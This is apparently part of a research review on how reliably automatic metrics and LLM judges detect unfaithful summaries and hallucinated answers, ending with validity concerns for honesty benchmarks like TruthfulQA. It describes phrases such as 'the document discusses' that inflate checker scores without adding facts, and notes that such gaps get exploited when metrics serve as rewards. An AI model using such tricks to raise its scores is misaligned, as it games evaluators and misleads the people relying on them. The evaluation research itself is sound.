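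All six metrics separated faithful from unfaithful summaries best on the easy cases and did substantially worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv declined sharply, while the other four declined less on the medium cases.

Even a perfect metric would do somewhat worse on the hard cases, because more of them have wrong labels. If 7% of labels are wrong at random and the network predicts the true answer 75% of the time, then about 18% of the cases it appears to get wrong have wrong labels, compared with about 2% of those it appears to get right. But label errors cannot explain why some metrics fell much further than others, because all six were scored against the same labels.

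### Corrections and harmless rewording

Ramprasad and Wallace also compared how the metrics respond to factual corrections and to rewording. They took summaries that annotators had marked as inconsistent, each paired with a minimally corrected version. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or reword summaries without changing the facts. A good metric's score should rise after a correction and stay about the same after a rewording.

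Only the LLM judge reliably gave higher scores after factual corrections and stable scores after harmless edits. QuestEval's scores did not improve meaningfully after corrections. SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were overly sensitive to harmless edits, and some metrics' scores changed more after harmless edits than after real corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to rewordings that added negation but kept the meaning, such as saying that someone "did not realize" something instead of "mistakenly believed" the opposite. GPT-4 may have introduced a few real errors while rewording, which would justify some of the lower scores, but Ramprasad and Wallace believe such errors were rare.

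They also added random sentences from the source to inconsistent summaries without fixing the errors. Scores on most metrics, though not QuestEval or the judge, rose about as much as when the errors were corrected, or more. Averaging would produce this effect. In the SummaC example, adding a copied sentence that scores 1 would raise the average from 0.67 to 0.75, even with the unsupported sentence unchanged.

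### Phrases that raise the score

Ramprasad and Wallace next looked for text that would raise scores without adding facts. For each metric, they took the highest-scoring fifth of summaries and searched them for characteristic word pairs. These included "the document" and "document discusses", so they tested the phrase "the document discusses". They also tested a sentence stating that the summary entails the information in the document. The exact wording varied slightly between metrics.

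Such a phrase without a summary scored more than 0.2 points above the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending it to a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. This increase was often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. The LLM judge's scores hardly changed.

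The effect on an individual summary can be much larger. In one of Ramprasad and Wallace's illustrative examples, AlignScore gave a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date 0.33 on its own and 0.76 with the sentence asserting entailment added after it. In another, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, only the first verdict would change, so a rise in the average score does not show how many verdicts would change.

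### When the source is wrong

The LLM judge was the most robust metric in all these tests, but facts it learned in training can influence its verdict when the source contradicts them. Overlap scores do not have this weakness. A judge of faithfulness should follow the source even if the source is false.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested this using claims from Wikipedia and articles altered to support false versions of those claims. For example, if an article about a Paris museum is rewritten to place the museum in Lyon, a summary that says "Lyon" is faithful to the article but false, while one that says "Paris" is true but unfaithful.

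GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the articles were accurate, and in 3.1% when the articles were altered and the unsupported summary was true. The average gap between the two scores also narrowed significantly with altered articles.

The judge therefore avoided this mistake in about 97% of cases, even with false sources. That error rate may be tolerable for ordinary news, but it matters more for fiction, outdated documents, recent changes and disputed claims, where the source often differs from what the model has learned. These results come from one small model, and newer judges could make the mistake more or less often.

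### Do unnatural inputs matter?

Hardly anyone would end a summary with "The document discusses," so one could object that the metrics were never meant for such text and that their scores on it are weak evidence of their accuracy on real summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace answer that people present these metrics as suitable for any document and summary, so it is unclear what would count as a normal input.

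The reply is reasonable when someone uses a metric once to compare systems that nobody has tuned to it. A strange phrase added to the end of a summary may inflate its score, but that does not make the metric less accurate on ordinary outputs. The reply is much less convincing when developers use the metric as a reward or to pick the best of many outputs, because both processes favour whatever raises the score. The phrase is also less artificial than it looks, since the researchers derived it from real summaries with high scores.

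Better evidence comes from outputs that nobody edited. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested three versions of MiniCheck and two LLM judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on claims sorted by ROUGE-2 precision against the source. For summaries and long answers to questions, the checkers detected only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. All five also tended to reject supported claims with low overlap.

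The first of these findings could also arise because an unsupported claim that copies most of its words from the source may contain only one wrong detail, which is hard for any reader to find. But that would not explain why the checkers reject faithful paraphrases. Both findings are what one would expect if overlap influences the verdict, and both apply to GPT-4 Turbo, a larger judge than the one that did well in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests. An LLM judge that is robust to added phrases may therefore still be influenced by overlap.

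### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The main public test of these checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims. Each claim comes with a document and a human label for whether the document supports it. The leaderboard averages balanced accuracy over the datasets. In Godbole and Jia's January 2025 analysis, the best version of MiniCheck averaged 77.4%. By November 2026, the best published score was 79.5%, about two points higher.

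Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report an equally high score of 79.5% for a system that their company sells. The system breaks a claim into parts, asks up to three commercial models about them and combines the answers by a fixed rule. One of the three, an unnamed general-purpose frontier model, scored 79.6% by itself on a sample of 2,992 claims. The full system scored 80.0% on the same sample, a difference within sampling error.

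This table gives the full system's results on five of the datasets, and the range for the six other systems with the highest averages.

| Dataset | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy | Six other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL (reasoning steps) | 96.0% | 85.3% | 90.6% | 88.6–91.6% |
| RAGTruth (answers and summaries) | 84.9% | 90.8% | 87.8% | 87.0–90.5% |
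| AggreFact-CNN (summaries) | 95.0% | 57.9% | 76.5% | 63.9–67.8% |
| AggreFact-XSum (summaries) | 64.9% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.5–78.6% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 60.5% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 59.0–60.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% | 77.8–79.5% |

The system made opposite errors on the two summarisation datasets. It accepted 42% of the unsupported summaries on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries often copy the source's wording, and rejected 35% of the supported ones on XSum, where summaries rephrase it. A dependence on overlap would produce this pattern, but there are other possible causes. The CNN/DailyMail claims are whole summaries, in which one wrong detail is easy to miss, and only 57 of them are unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson report that the errors their system caught there but one of its component models missed were mostly swapped sides and wrong times or quantities,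 as classified by AI agents rather than people.

Models with similar average accuracy can also make different mistakes. On ExpertQA, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while the best MiniCheck model had nearly the same two rates swapped. The two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, but a developer using them to look for errors would have found different ones.

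Some of the remaining errors are in the labels. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They judged 6.7% of the examples mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, readers needed to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. After they corrected or removed these examples, the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.0 to 86.0, and that of OpenAI's o1 from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck rose less, from 73.4 to 81.2, and fell from second place to fifth. (These scores average the F1 for supported and unsupported claims.)

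These gains are probably somewhat too large. Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels only where a language model's answer differed from the label and came with a plausible reason, so they would have missed wrong labels that matched the models' answers. However, they confirmed each correction by hand and left the four models used in the search out of the comparison. The cleaned scores still suggest that the best checkers are more accurate than the leaderboard indicates, and that a gap of a point or two between them is weak evidence that one is better.

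Errors at the leaderboard's level can badly distort an estimate of how often a system hallucinates. In the study by Ding and colleagues, annotators called 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful. If 60 of a system's 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same share, a checker with the average rates in the table would reject 46 of them, along with 170 of the 940 supported claims. Only about one rejection in five would be right, and the measured error rate would be 22% instead of 6%. On a dataset of meeting and interview summaries, Godbole and Jia found that some checkers overestimated every system's error rate and others underestimated it.

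### LLM judges on FACTS Grounding

LLM judges also produce the scores on FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark for long answers based on a supplied document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced the benchmark, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues) updated the judges in December 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each check whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A response with even one unsupported claim counts as inaccurate. The benchmark averages the two judges' results because models tend to favour their own outputs.

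The judges also mark a response as inaccurate if it does not properly address the request. Without this rule, a model could get a high score by saying very little. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell might reply that the company "faced challenges", which is faithful to the document but useless.

Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall that they report imply these counts:

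| Judge | Supported responses accepted | Unsupported responses rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 | 71.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the unsupported responses, and GPT-5 missed about a third while rejecting more than a quarter of the supported ones. Both judges were right less often than if they had accepted every response, which would have been correct 78.8% of the time but detected no errors. These decisions are harder than those in LLM-AggreFact because each covers a long response, while those in LLM-AggreFact usually cover a single sentence.

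On average, the two judges accepted 70% of the responses, compared with 79% for the human raters. In December 2025, the leading models were Gemini 2.5 Pro (74.2%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%), with margins of error of about two points. Those margins appear to reflect only the choice of prompts, not the judges' mistakes, so small differences between models are less certain than they look.

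## Relabelling experiments in question answering

In FACTS Grounding, the judges check each response against a document. Most tests of open question answering have only a question and a short gold answer, such as "1813", and "hallucination" there means a false answer. Many researchers labelled a model's answers true or false by whether their similarity to the gold answer passed a cut-off. They then treated these labels as the ground truth for testing *hallucination detectors*, methods that estimate whether an answer is wrong from the model's uncertainty or internal activity. In 2025 and 2026, several groups labelled such answers in other ways and found that some detectors did much worse than they had when tested against similarity labels.

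### From a similarity score to a label

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A language model answers each question in a dataset.
2. A program computes the ROUGE-L F1 between the answer and the reference. If the score is below a threshold, the program labels the answer a hallucination.
3. A detector gives each answer a suspicion score without using the reference.
4. Researchers compute the AUROC of the suspicion scores against these labels.

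Semantic entropy is one of the best-known hallucination detectors. The model answers the same question roughly ten times, and an entailment model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If group $c$ has probability $p(c)$, the suspicion score is $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$. This is zero when all the answers agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. The method treats consistency as a sign that an answer is correct, so it misses mistakes that the model repeats every time.

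The labels in step 2 depend on the threshold, and researchers have not agreed on one. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, and Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, list the rules in earlier studies:

- Kuhn and colleagues (2023), Duan and colleagues (2024), Chen and colleagues (2024) and Yin and colleagues (2024) counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was about 0.5 or more. Yin and colleagues also tried 0.3.
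- Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) used 0.3 according to one list, and a range from 0.1 to 1.0 according to the other.
- Aichberger and colleagues (2025) tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, for both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L.
- Chen and colleagues also used the similarity of sentence vectors, with a threshold of 0.9. Duan and colleagues set theirs at 0.5.

These thresholds are strict when the reference is short. If the reference is one word and an answer of $n$ words contains it, the ROUGE-L F1 is $2/(n+1)$. The answer can then have at most five words to score at least 0.3, and at most three to score at least 0.5. "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has twelve words and scores 0.15 against the reference "1813", so it is labelled a hallucination under both thresholds. But a wrong answer can pass both, as "23 episodes" does with a score of 0.5 against "24 episodes".

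Santilli and colleagues point out that researchers first used these metrics on systems trained on the same dataset, which had learned to answer in the style of the references. Researchers later applied the same metrics to general chat models, which have not learned that style and often reply in full sentences.

### ROUGE's labels against human judgments

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested the procedure on about 11,600 questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches. The answers came from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers labelled the answers once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini, which was given the question, the reference and the answer, and classified the answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They counted refusals as hallucinations.

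Of Mistral's answers on NQ-Open, 7.8% were correct according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. The prompt had asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", but the models often ignored this. When the prompt also included five examples of short answers, the figures were 20.9% for ROUGE and 35.8% for the judge.

To find out which labels were better, three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The published rates imply the counts in this table:

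| Labels from | Hallucinations caught | Correct answers wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.72 |

ROUGE caught almost every hallucination, but mainly because it flagged most of the answers. (One passage of the paper describes ROUGE as having high precision and missing many errors, which contradicts both these figures and the abstract.)

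The precision of 0.401 comes from a sample in which Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so it does not estimate ROUGE's precision on ordinary answers. If the judge's labels are taken as correct, ROUGE's precision over all of Mistral's answers was 0.63, or 0.74 with the five examples in the prompt. For Llama, the figures were 0.73 and 0.87. ROUGE therefore labels too many answers as hallucinations in general, but the problem is much smaller than it appears from the human study alone.

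### The same detectors under two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues then scored six detectors against both sets of labels. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's words were under the model, on average. Length-normalised entropy is a related measure computed over several sampled answers. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet measure how spread out the model's internal vectors are. The last row uses only the number of tokens in the answer, without a detector. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, with no examples in the prompt.

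| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
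| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

The paper's headline result is a 45.9% fall in AUROC for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels. That percentage is relative to the lower score; relative to the original score, the fall is 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing already scores 0.5. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

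That is also the largest fall for any of the six detectors. For Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy hardly changed on average, and length-normalised entropy improved. With five examples in the prompt, none of Llama's six averages changed by more than about 0.03, while Mistral's perplexity still fell by 0.14. So the size of the fall depends on the model and the prompt, and it seems to be greatest when answers are long and references are short.

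The labels also affect which detector looks best. With ROUGE labels, eRank ranks first for Llama and Eigenscore ranks first for Mistral, but with the judge's labels, semantic entropy ranks first for both. Janiak and colleagues had adapted eRank as a new detector, and ROUGE made it look misleadingly promising. Its AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open was 0.925 with ROUGE labels but 0.678 with the judge's.

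With ROUGE labels, answer length beat every detector for both models. A researcher who had included length as a baseline would have noticed that something was wrong.

### How a biased label can flatter a detector

Wrong labels do not necessarily favour one detector over another. Let $A$ be a detector's true AUROC, $\alpha$ the share of answers labelled correct that are really wrong, and $\beta$ the share of answers labelled hallucinations that are really correct. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, both among correct answers and among wrong ones, the measured AUROC is

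$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Mistakes of this kind move every detector's result towards 0.5 by the same factor. As long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, the detectors' ranking stays the same, apart from sampling noise.

Santilli and colleagues prove that the ranking of detectors can be wrong when the labelling mistakes and a detector's scores depend on the same thing. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 200 answers, 100 are short and 100 are long, and half of each group are correct. The labelling rule is right about every short answer but labels every long answer a hallucination. One detector gives long answers higher hallucination scores. Another ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.8.

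| Detector | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Flags long answers | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Ignores length | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Every answer labelled correct is short, while two thirds of those labelled hallucinations are long, so the first detector appears to work well. Although it is useless, it outscores the second, which loses credit for not flagging the 50 long answers that are correct but labelled hallucinations.

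ROUGE-L F1 has this bias because the length of the answer is in its denominator. In the data from Janiak and colleagues, answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. Many detectors depend on length as well. The simplest uses the probability of the whole answer,

$$p(\hat{y}\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L} p(\hat{y}_t\mid \hat{y}_{<t},x)$$

and treats improbable answers as suspicious. Each factor is below 1, so the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a twelve-token answer one of 0.28, although the model was equally sure of each token.

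Other detectors also correlate with answer length, though the link is less obvious. Janiak and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 (Llama) and 0.89 (Mistral) for Eigenscore, and 0.76 and 0.80 for eRank. Both detectors performed much worse when the labels changed, while semantic entropy, with lower correlations of 0.44 and 0.63, declined less. However, Llama's perplexity had a correlation of 0.84 with length and still did slightly better under the judge's labels, so length explains much of the drop but not all of it.

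Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods with seven ways of labelling answers, across four models and four datasets. Baselines that used only answer length were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but came last when the labels came from judges. They suggest that the same length bias may explain why an earlier benchmark ranked whole-answer probability so highly.

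Janiak and colleagues also lengthened Mistral's answers without adding facts, by repeating the sentences in them. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. It also rose on the other two datasets, even though the detector had not become any better at recognising false answers. The paper does not name the detector, though the starting values on two of the datasets match perplexity's. It also gives no figures for the same test with the judge's labels.

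Wrong answers still tended to be longer by the judge's labels, and length alone reached an AUROC of about 0.64 for both models, a low but meaningful baseline for detectors to beat. With five examples in the prompt, semantic entropy, which groups ten sampled answers by meaning, reached 0.732 for Mistral. This was only slightly better than the 0.713 reached by the average token count of those answers.

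### BERTScore and other ways to label answers

A metric that credits paraphrases might seem to solve the problem, since ROUGE gives "elevation" a score of zero when the reference is "relief", although both are acceptable answers to a question about what topographic maps show. But BERTScore did no better. Janiak and colleagues measured how well each metric separated the answers that the judge called correct from those it called hallucinations:

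| Metric | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.682 | 0.627 |

BERTScore matches every token, so it has no obvious way to avoid penalising long answers. If the answer is a sentence and the reference is one word, most of the answer's tokens have no good match, which lowers precision.

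ROUGE's AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92 is surprisingly high, and much better than its record on summaries. Word matching suits short factual answers because the right answer often has to contain a particular name or date. Much of the trouble comes from turning the score into a yes-or-no label at a threshold that few full sentences can reach.

Santilli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using 450 answers, each labelled by four people. Agreement between ROUGE-L F1 and the human labels varied greatly with the threshold, and the best threshold depended on the dataset and on how wordy the answers were. A badly chosen threshold gave nearly every answer the same label. ROUGE-L *recall* with a threshold of 1 did better than the other similarity rules. It requires only that the answer contain all the words of the reference in order, so extra words don't lower the score. The drawback is that a model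 could name several candidates and get credit if one of them matched the reference.

The prompted judge Qwen2.5-72B and AlignScore agreed best with people. Here both methods compared the answer with the reference, unlike the checkers in the last section, which compare a text with its source.

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, agree with Santilli and colleagues that most automatic metrics match existing labels poorly or inconsistently and that a language-model judge is the most dependable, though they did not test for length bias. They compared metrics with the labels on five sets of answers and dialogue responses. For BERTScore, computed against the background text that the model had received, the area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.43 to 0.83, where guessing gets about 0.50. The judge, GPT-4o-mini (which the paper calls GPT-4), had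 F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.84, but the two ranges are not directly comparable because the measures differ. Two of the five sets come from HaluEval, whose hallucinated responses ChatGPT was told to write, so they provide little evidence about natural mistakes.

On two of the sets, UniEval's consistency score classified every response as a hallucination. Because most of the responses in those sets were hallucinations, the score seemed to do well and agreed with more accurate metrics on most items.

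### Unsupported by the reference, or false?

A judge also needs to know what it is looking for. Valjakka and colleagues argue that automatic labels often answer the wrong question, because a short reference was never meant to list everything true that a good answer might contain. They separate two criteria. Let $a$ be an answer, $R$ the set of reference answers and $c$ a claim in $a$. The notation $R\models c$ means that the reference supports the claim, and $R\models\neg c$ means that it contradicts the claim. Each formula equals 1 if the answer is a hallucination and 0 otherwise, and taking the maximum over the claims means that one bad claim is enough:

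$$H_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\max_{c\in a}\;\mathbf{1}\big[R\not\models c\big]$$

$$H_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\max_{c\in a}\;\mathbf{1}\big[R\models\neg c\ \text{ or }\ c\text{ is checkable and false}\big]$$

The first formula flags any claim that the reference does not support. The second flags a claim only if it contradicts the reference or is a specific, checkable falsehood. The two give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail that is not in the reference. For example, when asked which city the River Yarra flows through, a model answered that it was Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The reference is just "Melbourne", so only the first formula counts the answer as a hallucination.

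Valjakka and colleagues call the first criterion "reference faithfulness", but the model in this example, unlike a system that summarises a source, was never given the reference or required to stay within it.

To compare the criteria in practice, they collected 900 answers to 300 questions from three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (which invites common misconceptions). One annotator labelled all the answers by the second criterion, using outside sources when the reference was not enough to decide. A second annotator labelled 300 of them, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.81. Refusals did not count as hallucinations, unlike in the study by Janiak and colleagues.

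The table gives each automatic method's agreement with the first annotator, measured by kappa. The thresholds for ROUGE-L and BERTScore were chosen on two thirds of the answers and tested on the remaining third, in rotation.

| Labels from | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Entailment by the reference | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
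| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

ROUGE-L reached even this modest agreement only with thresholds of about 0.03 to 0.07, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 used in earlier studies. With a one-word reference, a threshold of 0.07 accepts any answer of up to 27 words that contains that word. ROUGE-L now missed 81 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations, whereas at 0.3 it had flagged most correct answers. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more hallucinations through, because added words lower the score whether they are true or false.

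The entailment model applied the first criterion almost literally. It labelled 155 of Llama's 166 correct answers as hallucinations, because a one-word reference rarely entails a whole sentence.

### What the judge is asked

The two prompts explain most of the difference in GPT-5.4's results. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and forbade outside knowledge. The correctness prompt distinguished between details missing from the reference and details the reference contradicts. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers with the first prompt and 40 with the second.

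Claude Opus 4.7 changed little, but this does not make it the better judge under the faithfulness prompt. GPT-5.4 arguably followed the prompt, while Claude seems to have missed harmless additions that should have been flagged under it. This happened to bring Claude's labels closer to a standard the prompt did not describe. Valjakka and colleagues do not identify the cause of the difference between the models, but the difference means researchers can't predict a judge's labels from its general ability.

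The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, so the gain might have come from clearer instructions. Valjakka and colleagues checked this with GPT-5-mini by writing a short and a structured version of each prompt. The kappas over all 900 answers were:

| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Changing the criterion had a large effect in both formats. Adding structure barely improved results with the correctness prompt and worsened them with the faithfulness prompt, perhaps because the judge applied the unsuitable criterion more thoroughly.

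Another experiment tested whether true additions caused the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer, without rewriting anything. People checked the results and rejected two. In the remaining 138, the average length fell from 48 words to 16. Using the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini called 52.9% of the full answers hallucinations, but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to accepted, and four went the other way. Additions therefore account for more than half of these false alarms, but those that remained after shortening must have other causes.

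The correctness prompt did not help every judge. Llama-3-8B's agreement with the annotator fell on two of the three sets of answers, and it began to miss most hallucinations. It had passed a check with six simple cases, so understanding the rule was apparently not enough to apply it to real answers.

Even good judges are less reliable on long answers. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Some of these disagreements may be the annotator's errors, since long answers contain more claims to check. The judges' errors were less consistently in one direction than ROUGE's, so they should distort comparisons between detectors less. But they still depend on length, as many detectors do, so a study that takes its labels from a judge should also report how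 well answer length alone works as a detector.

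## What the episode implies for honesty and alignment evaluations

Like similarity metrics, honesty and alignment benchmarks use a score to stand for a property that nobody can observe directly. Researchers misread similarity metrics largely because they took evidence that a score measured one property, such as coverage, as evidence that it measured another, such as faithfulness. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and the kinds of evidence they ask for make a useful checklist for honesty benchmarks.

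### Kinds of validity evidence

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl considered how to validate a test of a trait that has no accepted measure. They proposed that researchers state how the trait should relate to other things, then check whether the scores show those relationships. Samuel Messick later argued that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, and that the effects of using the score matter too. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these ideas to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021).

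| Kind of evidence | What it should show | A finding from the record of faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers the construct and little else | ROUGE recall gives full marks to a summary that adds an invented word to the reference |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the construct | ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.20 with human labels of faithfulness on XSum |
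| Discriminant | Scores do not mainly follow something else | DAE, a trained faithfulness checker, had a correlation of 0.76 with copying and 0.38 with human ratings |
| Predictive | Scores predict outcomes outside the test | Only one of 34 papers compared BLEU with task outcomes, and its correlations were low or negative |
| Effects of use | Scores keep their meaning when people optimise them | Training one captioning system on CIDEr raised its hallucination rate from 8.4% to 13.6% |

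Convergent evidence can mislead on its own, because ratings of different qualities often rise and fall together.

Many language model benchmarks provide little of this evidence. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how researchers define what they are measuring, choose tasks and score answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

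### TruthfulQA

For *TruthfulQA*, S. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. A model trained to imitate web text may learn the same misconception. To find suitable questions, they discarded candidates that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model.

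An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replies "No comment" to every question would therefore score 100% for truthfulness, so Lin and colleagues also rated whether answers were informative. A human participant answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and the best version of GPT-3 answered 58% truthfully. The participant's answers were both truthful and informative for 87% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-3.

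Those results come from human ratings, which are expensive, so the study also tested automatic scores. Each question has a set $T$ of true reference answers and a set $F$ of false ones. For ROUGE-1 and BLEURT, the score of an answer $a$ is its similarity to the closest true reference minus its similarity to the closest false one:

$$\text{score}(a) = \max_{t\in T}\,\text{sim}(a,t)\;-\;\max_{f\in F}\,\text{sim}(a,f)$$

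This is better than comparing the answer with a single reference, because an answer that merely stays on topic resembles both sets and gains little. But people often deny a claim in nearly the same words used to make it. One true reference is "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot." GPT-3's false answer was "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis." Suppose these are the only two references and a model answers, correctly, "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you will not develop arthritis." Its ROUGE-1 is 0.61 against the true reference and 0.87 against the false one, so the score is −0.26. A larger set of references makes such mistakes less likely only if it includes a true reference with similar wording.

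The study also introduced GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 trained on about 22,000 labelled answers to classify them as true or false. When testing it on a model family, Lin and colleagues left that family's answers out of the training data. The last three columns show how often each method's label matched the human label.

| Answers from | True, according to people | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
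| GPT-3, smallest | 37% | 65.7% | 64.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-3, largest | 20% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3, largest, long answers | 36% | 66.6% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| UnifiedQA, largest | 54% | 68.1% | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| Human participant | 94% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 89.5% |

Over all 19 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy averages 72% for ROUGE-1, 74% for BLEURT and 90% for GPT-judge. Always choosing the more common label for each combination's answers would average 65%, so the similarity scores add little. ROUGE-1 reaches 89% on the largest GPT-3, but 80% of those answers were false, so labeling every answer false would already score 80%.

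GPT-judge is much better, but it tended to reject long, qualified or indirect answers. For example, it marked as false the human participant's explanation that Earth's gravity reaches the International Space Station but people inside it experience weightlessness. This weakness matters more now than in 2021, because current chat models probably write more like this than like GPT-3 did then. The judge was right about 89.5% of the participant's answers, while accepting every one would have been right 94% of the time. It was also trained on all 817 questions, because it was meant only for them, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would recognise falsehoods elsewhere.

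### Answering without the question

Alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the question. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model rejects the misconceptions being tested, since it could come from patterns in the answer options.

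In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a binary version that offers one true and one false answer. They chose each false answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in format and length. This removes much of the length cue and stops a model from picking the odd one out among several options. Nearly all models scored higher on the binary version, which Evans and colleagues take as evidence that the extra options had not given models a clear advantage. That inference is weak, because random guessing scores 50% with two options and less with more, so scores should rise anyway.

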